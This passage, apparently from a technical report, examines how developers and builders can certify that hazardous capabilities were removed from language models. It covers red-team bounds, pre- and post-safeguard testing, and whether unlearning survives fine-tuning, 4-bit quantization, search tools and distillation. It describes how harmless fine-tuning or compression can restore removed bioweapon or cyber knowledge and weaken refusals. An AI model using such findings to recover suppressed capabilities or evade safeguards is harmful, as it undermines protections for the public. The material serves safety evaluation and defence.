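Suppose that all these assumptions hold, and that testers made 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and never succeeded. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

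The result is about 1%, and dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests are compatible with any rate up to about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 successes, and someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers would need about three million attempts without a success to bring the bound down to one in a million.

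How much this matters depends on how quickly an attacker can recognise a success. They can find out in seconds whether a piece of attack software works, and try again if it doesn't. Discovering a wrong step in a biological protocol may take months of laboratory work. The same 1% is therefore more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI takes persistence into account when reporting one of its tests, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers over a conversation. It counts a defence as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

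The calculation also favors the developer because it assumes independent attempts, which are rare in practice. Testers commonly write a limited number of tasks and run each several times. If they ran 30 tasks ten times each, and success depends almost entirely on the task, they have the equivalent of 30 independent attempts and the bound rises to 9.5%. Testers can't tell from the results how much to correct for this, since 300 failures look the same whether or not the repeats added information.

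The testers' requests also aren't a fair sample of what attackers will send. Charnock and colleagues note that querying a model can't efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs. Attackers look for whatever wording, language or tool works, and once they find it they can use it every time and share it. Their success rate could then be close to 100% even if the testers' average was near zero. OpenAI added a similar caution to its alignment tests of Astra six days after publishing the card, saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

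### Results before and after safeguards

A model can score low simply because it refuses to answer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers test each model twice, first in a version that refuses nothing and then with its safeguards in place. The first result estimates what someone could do with the model if they got round the safeguards, and the second estimates how well the safeguards work.

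They tried this on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the "before" figure from about 400 WMDP chemistry questions, which are mild enough that the released models almost never refused them. For the "after" figure, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

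o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on accuracy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the 39 dangerous requests, and the other three models with 10–15%, or only about four to six requests. o1 and GPT-4o thus had similar knowledge but complied at very different rates. The verdict also depends on the accuracy threshold. If 60% is too high, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before deployment, and o1 is acceptable only behind a controlled interface. If 80% is tolerable, all four pass. Bowen and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of their method, which still applies even though the models are now old.

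The same paper reviewed what companies published. OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining how low, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. For Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, Meta published only one sentence about its tests for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for malicious actors, but didn't specify which version it had tested.

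One objection is that a developer needs to show only that the model can't do the harm or that it reliably refuses, not both. Bowen and colleagues answer that both results help in planning for more capable models. A downstream builder has a more immediate reason to want both, because adapting the model may weaken its refusals, and the "after" figure may then not apply to the builder's product.

Unlearning complicates the comparison because it is also a safeguard. A builder would want separate scores for the original model, the unlearned model with its refusals removed, and the released model. If the developer publishes only the released model's score, the builder can't tell whether the unlearning had any effect.

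### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators could supply the missing figures if developers gave them enough access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, separate from the assurance levels in the auditing proposal, and believe these access levels match three standards in the code.

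| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, with filters on or off, including a version without refusal training; read its written reasoning | Topics left out of the training data; brief statements about internal tests; details of the safeguards | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data and see the probability of each output token | Also how the developer ran its internal tests | At least 20 |
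| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal activations; fine-tune it with an objective of their own | Also what the training data contains and how the developer filtered it; full internal reports | More than 20 |

At AL1, evaluators can tell refusal from inability because they can query a version of the model that doesn't refuse. But they can only ask it questions, so AL1 is a poor basis for certifying that a capability has been removed. At AL2, they can fine-tune the model, which gives a more reliable estimate of the most it can do. If the claim rests on data filtering, evaluators at AL1 and AL2 learn which topics the developer meant to exclude, but only at AL3 do they get enough detail to judge whether the filtering succeeded.

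In January 2026, outside evaluations fell well short of this. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test them, and none seemed to have tried AL3's deeper access on a model with private weights. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers to provide.

Anyone can inspect an open-weight model's activations and fine-tune it for as long as they like. But outsiders still lack information about the training data and, in most cases, access to the model as it was before unlearning.

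### How the system cards of 2026 word it

The conclusions in recent system cards are mostly about thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. A builder that read only "CB-2 not reached" could think the model has no knowledge of dangerous biology, when Anthropic assumes it can help with known weapons.

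A model that has not crossed a threshold may be just below it or far below it. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The age of the tests matters too. When MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of had first appeared in a card from May 2026, about three months before Mythos 5.1 was released.

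When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, a builder should plan as if the model has it, even though the statement is weaker than a finding that it does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A builder that had dismissed the August statement as a formality would have had less than a month to reconsider.

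Other statements are about limits on access to a capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards. Fable, the general-use version, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI likewise planned to let only a group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. These limits protect companies that build on the services, but the models still have the capabilities.

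The claim that a model lacks a capability would be stronger than a statement about a threshold, a precaution or a filter. It would cover the model without its safeguards, and so also what a builder can do with downloaded weights. A builder should be careful not to infer it from any of those statements.

### When a bounded claim is enough

Testing still has value despite these limits. Safety cases in other industries don't prove that harm is impossible either, and they apply to one use in one setting. Goemans and colleagues expect even an imperfect safety case to make the reasoning more rigorous and show people where they disagree. Bowen and colleagues would treat test results as lower bounds on what a model can do and leave a safety margin.

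A developer's certificate might likewise state that five specialists spent 20 working days on the released weights, at full precision, with refusals removed and fine-tuning allowed, and attempted 300 different tasks without success. It would give the tasks' general subject, the date and the exact model version. The version matters because a supplier may update a model outside the control of the company that built a system on it (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*).

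The hospital laboratory company could use such a statement. Its users are laboratory staff, who have less time and skill for this than the specialists and can't fine-tune the assistant. If the company expected ten malicious requests a year, all similar to the tested ones, the 1% bound would mean at most about one success in ten years. This estimate doesn't cover a well-funded group, but such a group could download the original weights and would have little reason to go through a hospital's assistant. A bounded claim may therefore be enough for the risk that the company's own product adds, provided that the product still behaves like the model the specialists tested.

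## Whether the removal lasts when a builder changes the model

The hospital laboratory company fine-tuned the certified model, compressed it to 4 bits and connected it to a search tool. Fine-tuning is the most serious problem for an unlearned model, because even harmless text can bring the removed knowledge back. Compression does less damage on average, but it is hard to predict which models it will affect. A search tool does not change the weights, but it can still supply whatever knowledge the developer removed.

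### Fine-tuning on harmless text

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) compares three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, one of the models on which Li and colleagues first tried RMU. One version used RMU. Another used ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which steers the model towards coherent but harmless answers on hazardous topics. The third used K-FADE, the paper's own method. The original model answered 64.3% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and all three unlearned versions scored about 30%. Their MMLU scores were within two points of the original's 58.4%. A certifier relying on these two tests, as is usual, would have rated the three versions as equally good.

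McKinney and colleagues then gave each version a little further training. In one condition they used WikiText, the Wikipedia articles in RMU's usual retain set, which is meant to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge. This training alone returned the RMU and ELM versions to the original model's biology score. The knowledge was probably still in the weights, and the training undid whatever had kept the models from using it, since Wikipedia articles are unlikely to have taught them that much biology so quickly.

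K-FADE resisted WikiText better than the other two, probably because of how it protects ordinary behaviour. It first estimates how much the model's outputs on the retain set react to small changes in the weights, and stores these sensitivities in a matrix G. If $E_F$ is the model's error on the forget set and θ its weights, K-FADE looks for the change δ that raises this error most while disturbing the retain set by no more than a fixed amount:

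$$\max_{\delta}\; E_F(\theta+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^{\top}G\,\delta\le\epsilon^2$$

For small changes to the weights, the best direction is $G^{-1}\nabla E_F$. The gradient $\nabla E_F$ is the direction in which the error on the forget set rises fastest, and $G^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of it that most affect the model's behavior on ordinary text. Further training on ordinary text should therefore do little to move the weights back.

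That protection was much weaker when McKinney and colleagues trained the models on biology papers with no hazardous content, and K-FADE's removal did not last either. They conclude that none of the methods they tested withstands fine-tuning. This is a problem for the hospital laboratory company, whose manuals are more like biology papers than an encyclopedia.

### Why harmless text does this

Fine-tuning can revive forgotten knowledge even when the new text is on a different topic. BLUR, a benchmark for relearning, had found that text closer in topic to the forgotten material brought more of it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies two flaws in that comparison. The collections of text differed in size, so models trained for longer on some than on others. BLUR also measured recovery at one fixed point, although recovery rises and falls during training.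 When Yoon and colleagues equalised the amount of training and took the highest score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler revived about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

They think the form of the sentences used in later training matters more than the topic. To test this, they used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned all of them. They made the model forget ten authors, trained it on one of two sets of harmless questions, and then checked whether it could give the ten authors' full names again. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and even included the forgotten names. The second consisted of questions about different authors' full names, in much the same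 wording as the test.

To measure how alike two sentences are, they counted the single-character edits d needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

The similarly worded questions about strangers scored an average of 0.45 for similarity to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. The questions about strangers brought back more names with all three unlearning methods in the experiment. In one condition, only the questions about strangers brought back any names.

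Yoon and colleagues also found that the model represented the similarly worded questions much as it represented the forgotten ones, and that training on either pushed the weights in similar directions. Unlearning seems to have worked partly by teaching the model to fail at a certain kind of question, so training on that kind of question undid it. Counting characters is a crude way to measure sentence form, and names of invented authors are very different from virology. Still, the result suggests that checking training data for dangerous topics is a weak precaution. The hospital laboratory company could find none in its manuals and still revive the knowledge by training on them.

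### What the developer can do about fine-tuning

Yoon and colleagues propose that the developer paraphrase the forget set into many forms before unlearning, so that the model can't meet the training objective just by failing on one kind of sentence. They report that this consistently reduced relearning and sped up forgetting, and that the model lost less of its general usefulness.

Other methods are designed to keep the capability removed when the weights later change. Sharpness-aware minimization, for example, looks for weights where small changes hardly alter the outputs, so that fine-tuning has less effect. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested it on small models, along with a method that adds noise to the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. Both lost much of their effect as the further training became more intensive. McKinney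 and colleagues add that methods built to resist fine-tuning tend to disturb more of the model's other behaviour. People trying to recover a removed capability from downloaded weights have generally succeeded against existing unlearning methods.

A developer can also accept that fine-tuning will weaken the removal, and repeat it afterwards. McKinney and colleagues did this without running the unlearning again. They took the change that unlearning had made to the original weights and added it to the fine-tuned ones:

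$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

This lowered the biology score again, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set itself, and it worked much better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. The method suits a developer that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers. A company with a downloaded copy can't compute the term in brackets because it doesn't have the original weights, and publishing that term would amount to publishing the original model. The hospital laboratory company would have to send its fine-tuned model back to the developer, and somebody would then need to retest both the removal and the advice on handling cultures.

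### Compression to 4 bits

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Compressing a model to a 4-bit format rounds each weight to one of only 16 values, scaled to fit each group of weights. If unlearning moved a weight by much less than the gap between neighboring values, the rounded weight will usually be the same as if the unlearning had never happened.

*Forgetting That Sticks* estimates how large this effect should be. Suppose that unlearning changes n weights and may raise the model's loss on the retain set by at most ε. The paper derives a limit on how far each weight can move:

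$$|\Delta\theta_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{n\,\bar F}}$$

Here $\bar F$ is the average sensitivity of the retain-set loss to those weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, with n at 8.03 billion, ε at 0.02 and $\bar F$ around 1, the limit is about 0.0000022. The narrowest gap in the common 4-bit format NF4 is about 0.00084, or about 380 times the limit. A method could make changes large enough to cross that gap only if it changed fewer than about 57,000 of the eight billion weights.

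Much of the forgetting survived in the experiments, though by this argument almost all of it should have vanished. One likely reason is that some weights lie close to a rounding boundary. A tiny change takes them across it, and they then move by a whole gap, so part of the unlearning survives the rounding. Some of the results follow, as percentages of questions answered correctly. The 4-bit scores for Qwen are the scores before compression plus the reported change.

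| Model and WMDP subject | Method | Original model | After unlearning | After 4-bit compression | MMLU, original → unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | Gradient ascent | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 60.3 → 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | NPO | 76.3 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 60.3 → 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | MANSU | 76.3 | 43.0 | 39.0 | 60.3 → 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | NPO | 53.3 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 60.3 → 53.8 |
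| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | MANSU | 53.3 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 60.3 → 58.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B, cybersecurity | GU+SimNPO | 53.7 | 33.3 | 44.3 | 74.1 → 71.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B, cybersecurity | MANSU | 53.7 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 74.1 → 72.1 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains the model to prefer the forget set's answers less, and GU+SimNPO combines a simpler version of NPO with protection for the retain set. MANSU is the paper's own method.

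The clearest failure is GU+SimNPO on Qwen. Unlearning had lowered the cybersecurity score by about 20 points, and compression restored 11 of them. Compression also restored five points on Llama after gradient ascent, though that method had already ruined the model's general knowledge. But the paper's general claim that existing methods fail under 4-bit compression is too strong. With NPO on Llama, compression lowered the biology and chemistry scores slightly further. With NPO on Qwen, it raised the biology score by 3.7 points. A builder therefore can't tell whether the removal will last just from knowing which method was used. Some of the smaller differences may also be noise, since the paper treats 1.6 points as within the variation of its measurements.

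MANSU aims to make changes that survive rounding. It first traces which parts of the network contribute to answers on the forget set, and confines its changes to about 3% of the weights. Within those parts, it leaves alone the weights that matter most to the retain set. It then enlarges every change that rounding would otherwise erase. MANSU was the only method in the comparison whose scores fell after compression in all eight combinations of model and test set.

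But MANSU guarantees only that a changed weight will still differ after rounding, which doesn't establish that the knowledge has gone, and the implementation estimates the width of the gap only to within an order of magnitude. After compression, the Llama model still answered 39% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On Qwen, MANSU removed so little cybersecurity knowledge that its compressed model scored higher than the GU+SimNPO model, even though the GU+SimNPO model had lost half its forgetting. A builder should look at the final score as well as how much it changed.

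### Good answers after compression don't show that a model is safe

Companies that compress a model commonly check whether it still answers well, and may take a good result as a sign that nothing important has changed. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and storage format. Kadadekar ran the same quality and safety tests on each combination, including whether the model refused harmful requests.

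In nine combinations, quality improved or stayed within two points of the baseline while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, which refused 68 points less often even though its main quality score rose by 8.5 points. The size of the drop depends on how refusals are counted, and the largest change was 57 points when a language model acted as judge.

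Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than three points, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six models stored in it. "Tested at 4 bits" is therefore too vague for a certificate. There was also no general rule linking quality to safety, because for every pair of quality and safety measures, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

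None of these models had undergone unlearning, so the results apply most directly to a certificate that rests on refusal training. For an unlearned model, they are a reason to repeat the hazard tests on the compressed version even if its MMLU score looks fine. Kadadekar offers a first check that takes less work and measures how much the wording of the refusals has changed. It flagged all nine dangerous combinations and a borderline one. But Kadadekar calibrated the check on these same models, so a company with a different setup would have to recalibrate it.

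### Filtered training data and search tools

Models that never learned the material hold up much better under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues put their filtered models through up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the comparison models, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

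300 million tokens would fill more than 4,000 manuals of 50,000 words each. The hospital laboratory company is unlikely to have a tenth of that much text, and its manuals don't cover weapons. A model whose developer filtered the training data well is still a much safer basis for a fine-tuned product than an unlearned model, if the company has the choice.

This advantage doesn't extend to the search tool, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering needs to be combined with other defences.

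The builder has more control here than the developer, because it decides which sources the tool can reach. A laboratory assistant probably doesn't need the open web. If the builder limited the tool to approved manuals and official safety guidance, someone could read all of them before release. The model's ability to use material in its prompt would then be helpful, since a model that never learned how to handle *Brucella* could find the answer in a manual.

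An RMU-treated model presumably scrambles hazardous text even when a search tool supplies it. That could block dangerous instructions about an organism, but it could also garble a safety page about the same organism. The company should test the assistant both with and without the relevant page supplied.

### Why distillation makes removal sturdier

If unlearned models relearn quickly because the old knowledge is still in their weights, a developer could move the behaviour into new weights through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Developers already use distillation to make smaller models that are cheaper to run.

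Lee and colleagues first showed why unlearning within a model's existing weights may not be enough, however well it seems to work. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on English alone to represent perfect removal of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical on both languages, so that by the usual tests of behaviour the bilingual model had lost its Korean.

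Researchers trained a bilingual model and a new model with random starting weights to imitate the same English-only teacher. When they then trained both on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the new model, which learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division instead. Models can therefore give nearly the same answers and still differ greatly in how easily a lost skill returns, which seriously limits any certificate based only on answers.

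The removal lasts better in the student because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. The distillation text may include Korean, but the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions rather than to predict the actual next word. If the teacher's predictions about Korean are useless, the student can't learn Korean from distillation, even if the teacher's weights still encode it.

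This also worked with teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning, including with RMU, but the result depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right. A teacher unlearned with a rival method scored 80% and 1.3% respectively, and the removal lasted better in its student.

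Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0 nothing changes, while at α = 1 and β = 1 the model starts from scratch. The developer then distils the unlearned model's behaviour into the damaged copy until the copy works properly again. More damage makes the removal more robust, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about all of it.

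Those figures come from small models with artificial tasks, and 60% of the cost of training a large commercial model is still a lot of money. The more realistic test used Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, with a milder setting and distillation on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. Relearning slowed in every configuration, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, which is plausible, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

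If a developer was going to distil the model anyway, unlearning the capability in the teacher model first adds little to the cost. A model small enough for a hospital server could well be distilled, so the company should ask whether the developer removed the capability before or after distilling. If it was removed afterwards, the student model had already learned it, and the removal is as fragile as any other unlearning.

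### What a certificate would have to state

A certificate that builders could use after changing the model would need to be specific about several things:

- **The removal.** Whether the developer filtered the training data or unlearned the material later, and whether it distilled the model afterwards.
- **Fine-tuning.** How much the claim allows and on what kind of text, with hazard scores from after that training. One test should use text from a neighbouring field, because a removal that survives an encyclopedia may not survive biology papers.
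- **Compression.** The exact method and format, with hazard scores for each compressed version.
- **Tools.** Whether the claim covers only what the weights contain, or also what the model can do with documents and search results.
- **Combinations.** Whether anyone tested the changes together. The experiments on fine-tuning and compression mostly made one change at a time, while the hospital laboratory company made three.

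To save memory, companies also compress the cache a model keeps while it writes, which holds "keys" and "values", intermediate results for the text so far. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, ran GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, with the same stored weights and different cache formats. With 8 bits for keys and 4 for values, 95.8% of its predictions matched those of the uncompressed version. With 4 bits for keys and 8 for values, which uses the same amount of memory, only 85.1% matched. A certificate that identified the model by its weights file would not distinguish between these two versions.

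No one can test every permitted change, so a mathematical guarantee for a whole family of changes would be valuable. Eamaz and Soltanalian provide one for certain edits to a model's final layer, which gives each possible next token a score. Let $m_{wk}$ be the lead of the winning token w over a rival k. Let $L_w$ and $L_k$ be the most that all the permitted edits together could shift each score. The winner stays the same under every combination of edits if, for every rival,

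$$L_w+L_k<m_{wk}$$

They used this to choose 27,550 final-layer weights in OLMoE-1B-7B whose signs may flip in any combination. They then checked the model on 8,192 fresh passages with four-token continuations. From these checks, they calculated that the chance of any permitted combination changing a required prediction on a new passage was at most 0.22% with one cache format and 0.26% with another.

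In principle, a guarantee like this could carry a certificate over to an edited model. If the certified model failed every question in a hazard test, and the edits can't change its answers to those questions, the edited model fails them too. But the guarantee covers edits to listed weights in one layer, whereas compressing a model to 4 bits alters weights throughout it. Eamaz and Soltanalian also compare each edited model with the unedited one in the same cache format, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes caused by the cache compression itself. They derive separate bounds on how much compression adds to a model's average loss, but an average over ordinary text is weak evidence of how the model responds to rare and carefully chosen requests.

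Fine-tuning is a harder problem because its purpose is to change the model's predictions, so a guarantee that they stay the same can't apply. The company would need a guarantee that the model can learn the manuals while its answers to dangerous questions stay as bad as they were before. Eamaz and Soltanalian don't attempt this. For compression, the developer can simply release the common 4-bit versions itself and publish hazard scores for each. After fine-tuning, someone has to rerun the hazard tests, and a small builder will probably need the developer or an outside evaluator to do it.

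## What else a model loses when a capability is removed

A builder that reruns the hazard tests on its fine-tuned, compressed model can find out whether the dangerous knowledge is still inaccessible, but not whether useful knowledge was lost at the same time. The hospital laboratory's assistant could pass every hazard test and still tell the technician to work at the open bench.

### Why removing one fact weakens others

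Any change to the weights that makes the unwanted answer less likely can lower the forget loss, and there are usually many such changes. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" as an example. A model may stop finishing it with "Paris" because it has lost the link between France and Paris, lost the meaning of "capital", or stopped expecting an answer after "is". All of these lower the forget loss, but losing the meaning of "capital" would also impair how the model handles every sentence about capitals.

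To see how far the damage spreads, they worked out the weight change that unlearning the Paris sentence would make in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model. They did the same for other sentences and compared the directions of the changes:

$$\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)=\frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\|\Delta_1\|\,\|\Delta_2\|}$$

A value of 1 means two changes point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. For "The capital of Spain is Madrid" the value was 0.84, which Sondej and Yang describe as unlearning that sentence 84% as strongly as the one about Paris. If the two changes are the same size, a small step that raises the model's error on Paris by one unit raises its error on Madrid by about 0.84 units. Sondej and Yang didn't count wrong answers, so 0.84 doesn't mean the model forgot Madrid 84% of the time.

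The value is so high because of how training computes a weight change. Within one layer, the change for a single token is the product of the activation a coming into the layer and an error signal g coming back from the output. The similarity of two changes is therefore also a product:

$$\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)=\cos(a_1,a_2)\cdot\cos(g_1,g_2)$$

Two sentences about capitals produce nearly the same activations and similar error signals because most of what the model represents at that point is general (a capital, a country, an answer about to come) and only a little is specific to France. Less closely related facts, such as what diamond contains, scored around 8%. The same fact about Paris scored only 4% when stated in Portuguese. Unlearning can thus be both too broad and too narrow, weakening a different fact in English far more than the same fact in another language.

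Sondej and Yang think that unlearning hazardous biology probably also disrupts many harmless biological concepts. This would help explain why training on harmless biology papers restored the removed knowledge in McKinney and colleagues' experiments, since it would repair the concepts that harmless and hazardous biology share. Sondej and Yang also describe the existing biology and cybersecurity forget sets (the text a model is trained to unlearn) as mostly benign, so a developer who uses them is partly training the model to fail at ordinary science.

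The retain loss can do little to protect a model's knowledge of a neighbouring field when the retain set contains few texts from that field, as in the original RMU work.

### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) searches for this kind of damage. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well, that the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set. The last condition excludes knowledge that the developer meant to remove.

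They searched in two ways. For "adjacent" knowledge, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. If the forget set described mixing two dangerous substances, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For "latent" knowledge, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A judge model rated each answer, and the question-writer earned its highest reward when a valid question made the unlearned model produce gibberish. Another filter removed invalid questions and any that overlapped with the forget set.

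The study tested four unlearning methods on two 7-billion-parameter models. Three of the methods, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, were used to remove material on subjects such as drugs and weapons from a Mistral model. LLMU and GAKL both use gradient ascent; LLMU adds training on mismatched answers, and GAKL adds a penalty for changed outputs on the retain set. NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. For the fourth method, RMU, the study used the released version of Zephyr-7B with hazardous biology removed. The judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 10.

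| Method | Average score on adjacent questions | Adjacent answers scored 1 after unlearning | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

Before unlearning, none of the answers on adjacent topics had received a score of 1. After unlearning with RMU, the model could no longer coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, roughly the question a hospital trainee might ask in the first week.

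The paper's most quoted figure is that up to 98.7% of test cases got irrelevant or nonsensical answers. This was 74 of 75 questions from the latent search on the RMU model. Ko and colleagues kept those questions because the model failed them, so the figure shows that a search can find such failures, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The adjacent questions are better evidence for a builder because nobody chose them for their results, and the RMU model still gave answers of the lowest quality to 48 of 105.

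Standard benchmarks missed most of this, partly because they average over so many questions. If 2% of MMLU questions touched the damaged area, and the model fell from 60% correct on them to guessing at 25%, its overall score would drop by only 0.7 points. MMLU is also multiple choice, and a model may still pick the right letter when it can't write a usable paragraph. On MT-Bench, which requires written answers, LLMU's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 10, but RMU's fell only from 7.3 to 7.0. For the three methods used on Mistral, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose after unlearning, probably because its questions were the retain set.

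Ko and colleagues tried two kinds of repair, and neither worked well. Training the LLMU model on the holes they had found returned its adjacent scores to about their original level, but harmful answers also came back, in 10% of cases with one version of the repair and 90% with another. They then added the holes to the retain set and reran unlearning on the original model, for three rounds. The share of adjacent answers scored 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, and the search found new latent holes after every round. Each unlearning run seems to damage somewhat different places, so a builder can't assume that a list of failures from one release applies to the next.

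### Loss near the removed material

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, measured how close each retain-set example's internal representation was to those of the forget set, and how much the model's answer changed after unlearning. Unlearning did more damage to answers on examples closer to the forget set.

Another test used Llama 3 8B and a benchmark of real-world facts, such as the title of Stephen King's first novel. The benchmark has separate questions about neighbouring facts that the model should keep, scored by how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer. The original model scored 87.6 on these questions. After NPO it scored 72.1, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.3 to 62.8. One of the two versions of RULE, an earlier method based on reinforcement learning, did worse. It lowered the neighbour score to 61.4 but left the MMLU score at 63.3,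 so a certificate that reported only MMLU would have shown no loss.

The simplest case in Dolgova and Stich's *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows why distance matters. In linear regression, a model predicts w·x for an example x. One step of gradient ascent on a forgotten example $x_f$, where the model's error is r and the step size η, changes the prediction for another example $x_q$ by

$$\eta\, r\,(x_f\cdot x_q)$$

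Forgetting an example most affects other examples that point in the same direction, and doesn't affect those at right angles to it. In a language model, closeness in this sense depends on the model's representations and may not match a person's idea of related topics. For example, a sentence about Paris and one about Madrid are close partly because they have the same form.

Removing a capability can damage even distantly related knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026), which tries to predict this damage before a developer starts, found that the damage declined steadily with distance from the removed material in every setting but was still measurable further out. The damage also depended on what the developer wanted to remove. With the same model and method, the worst of 100 forget sets (the data a model is meant to forget) caused more than twice as much damage as the mildest. Some subjects were also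 more easily damaged than others.

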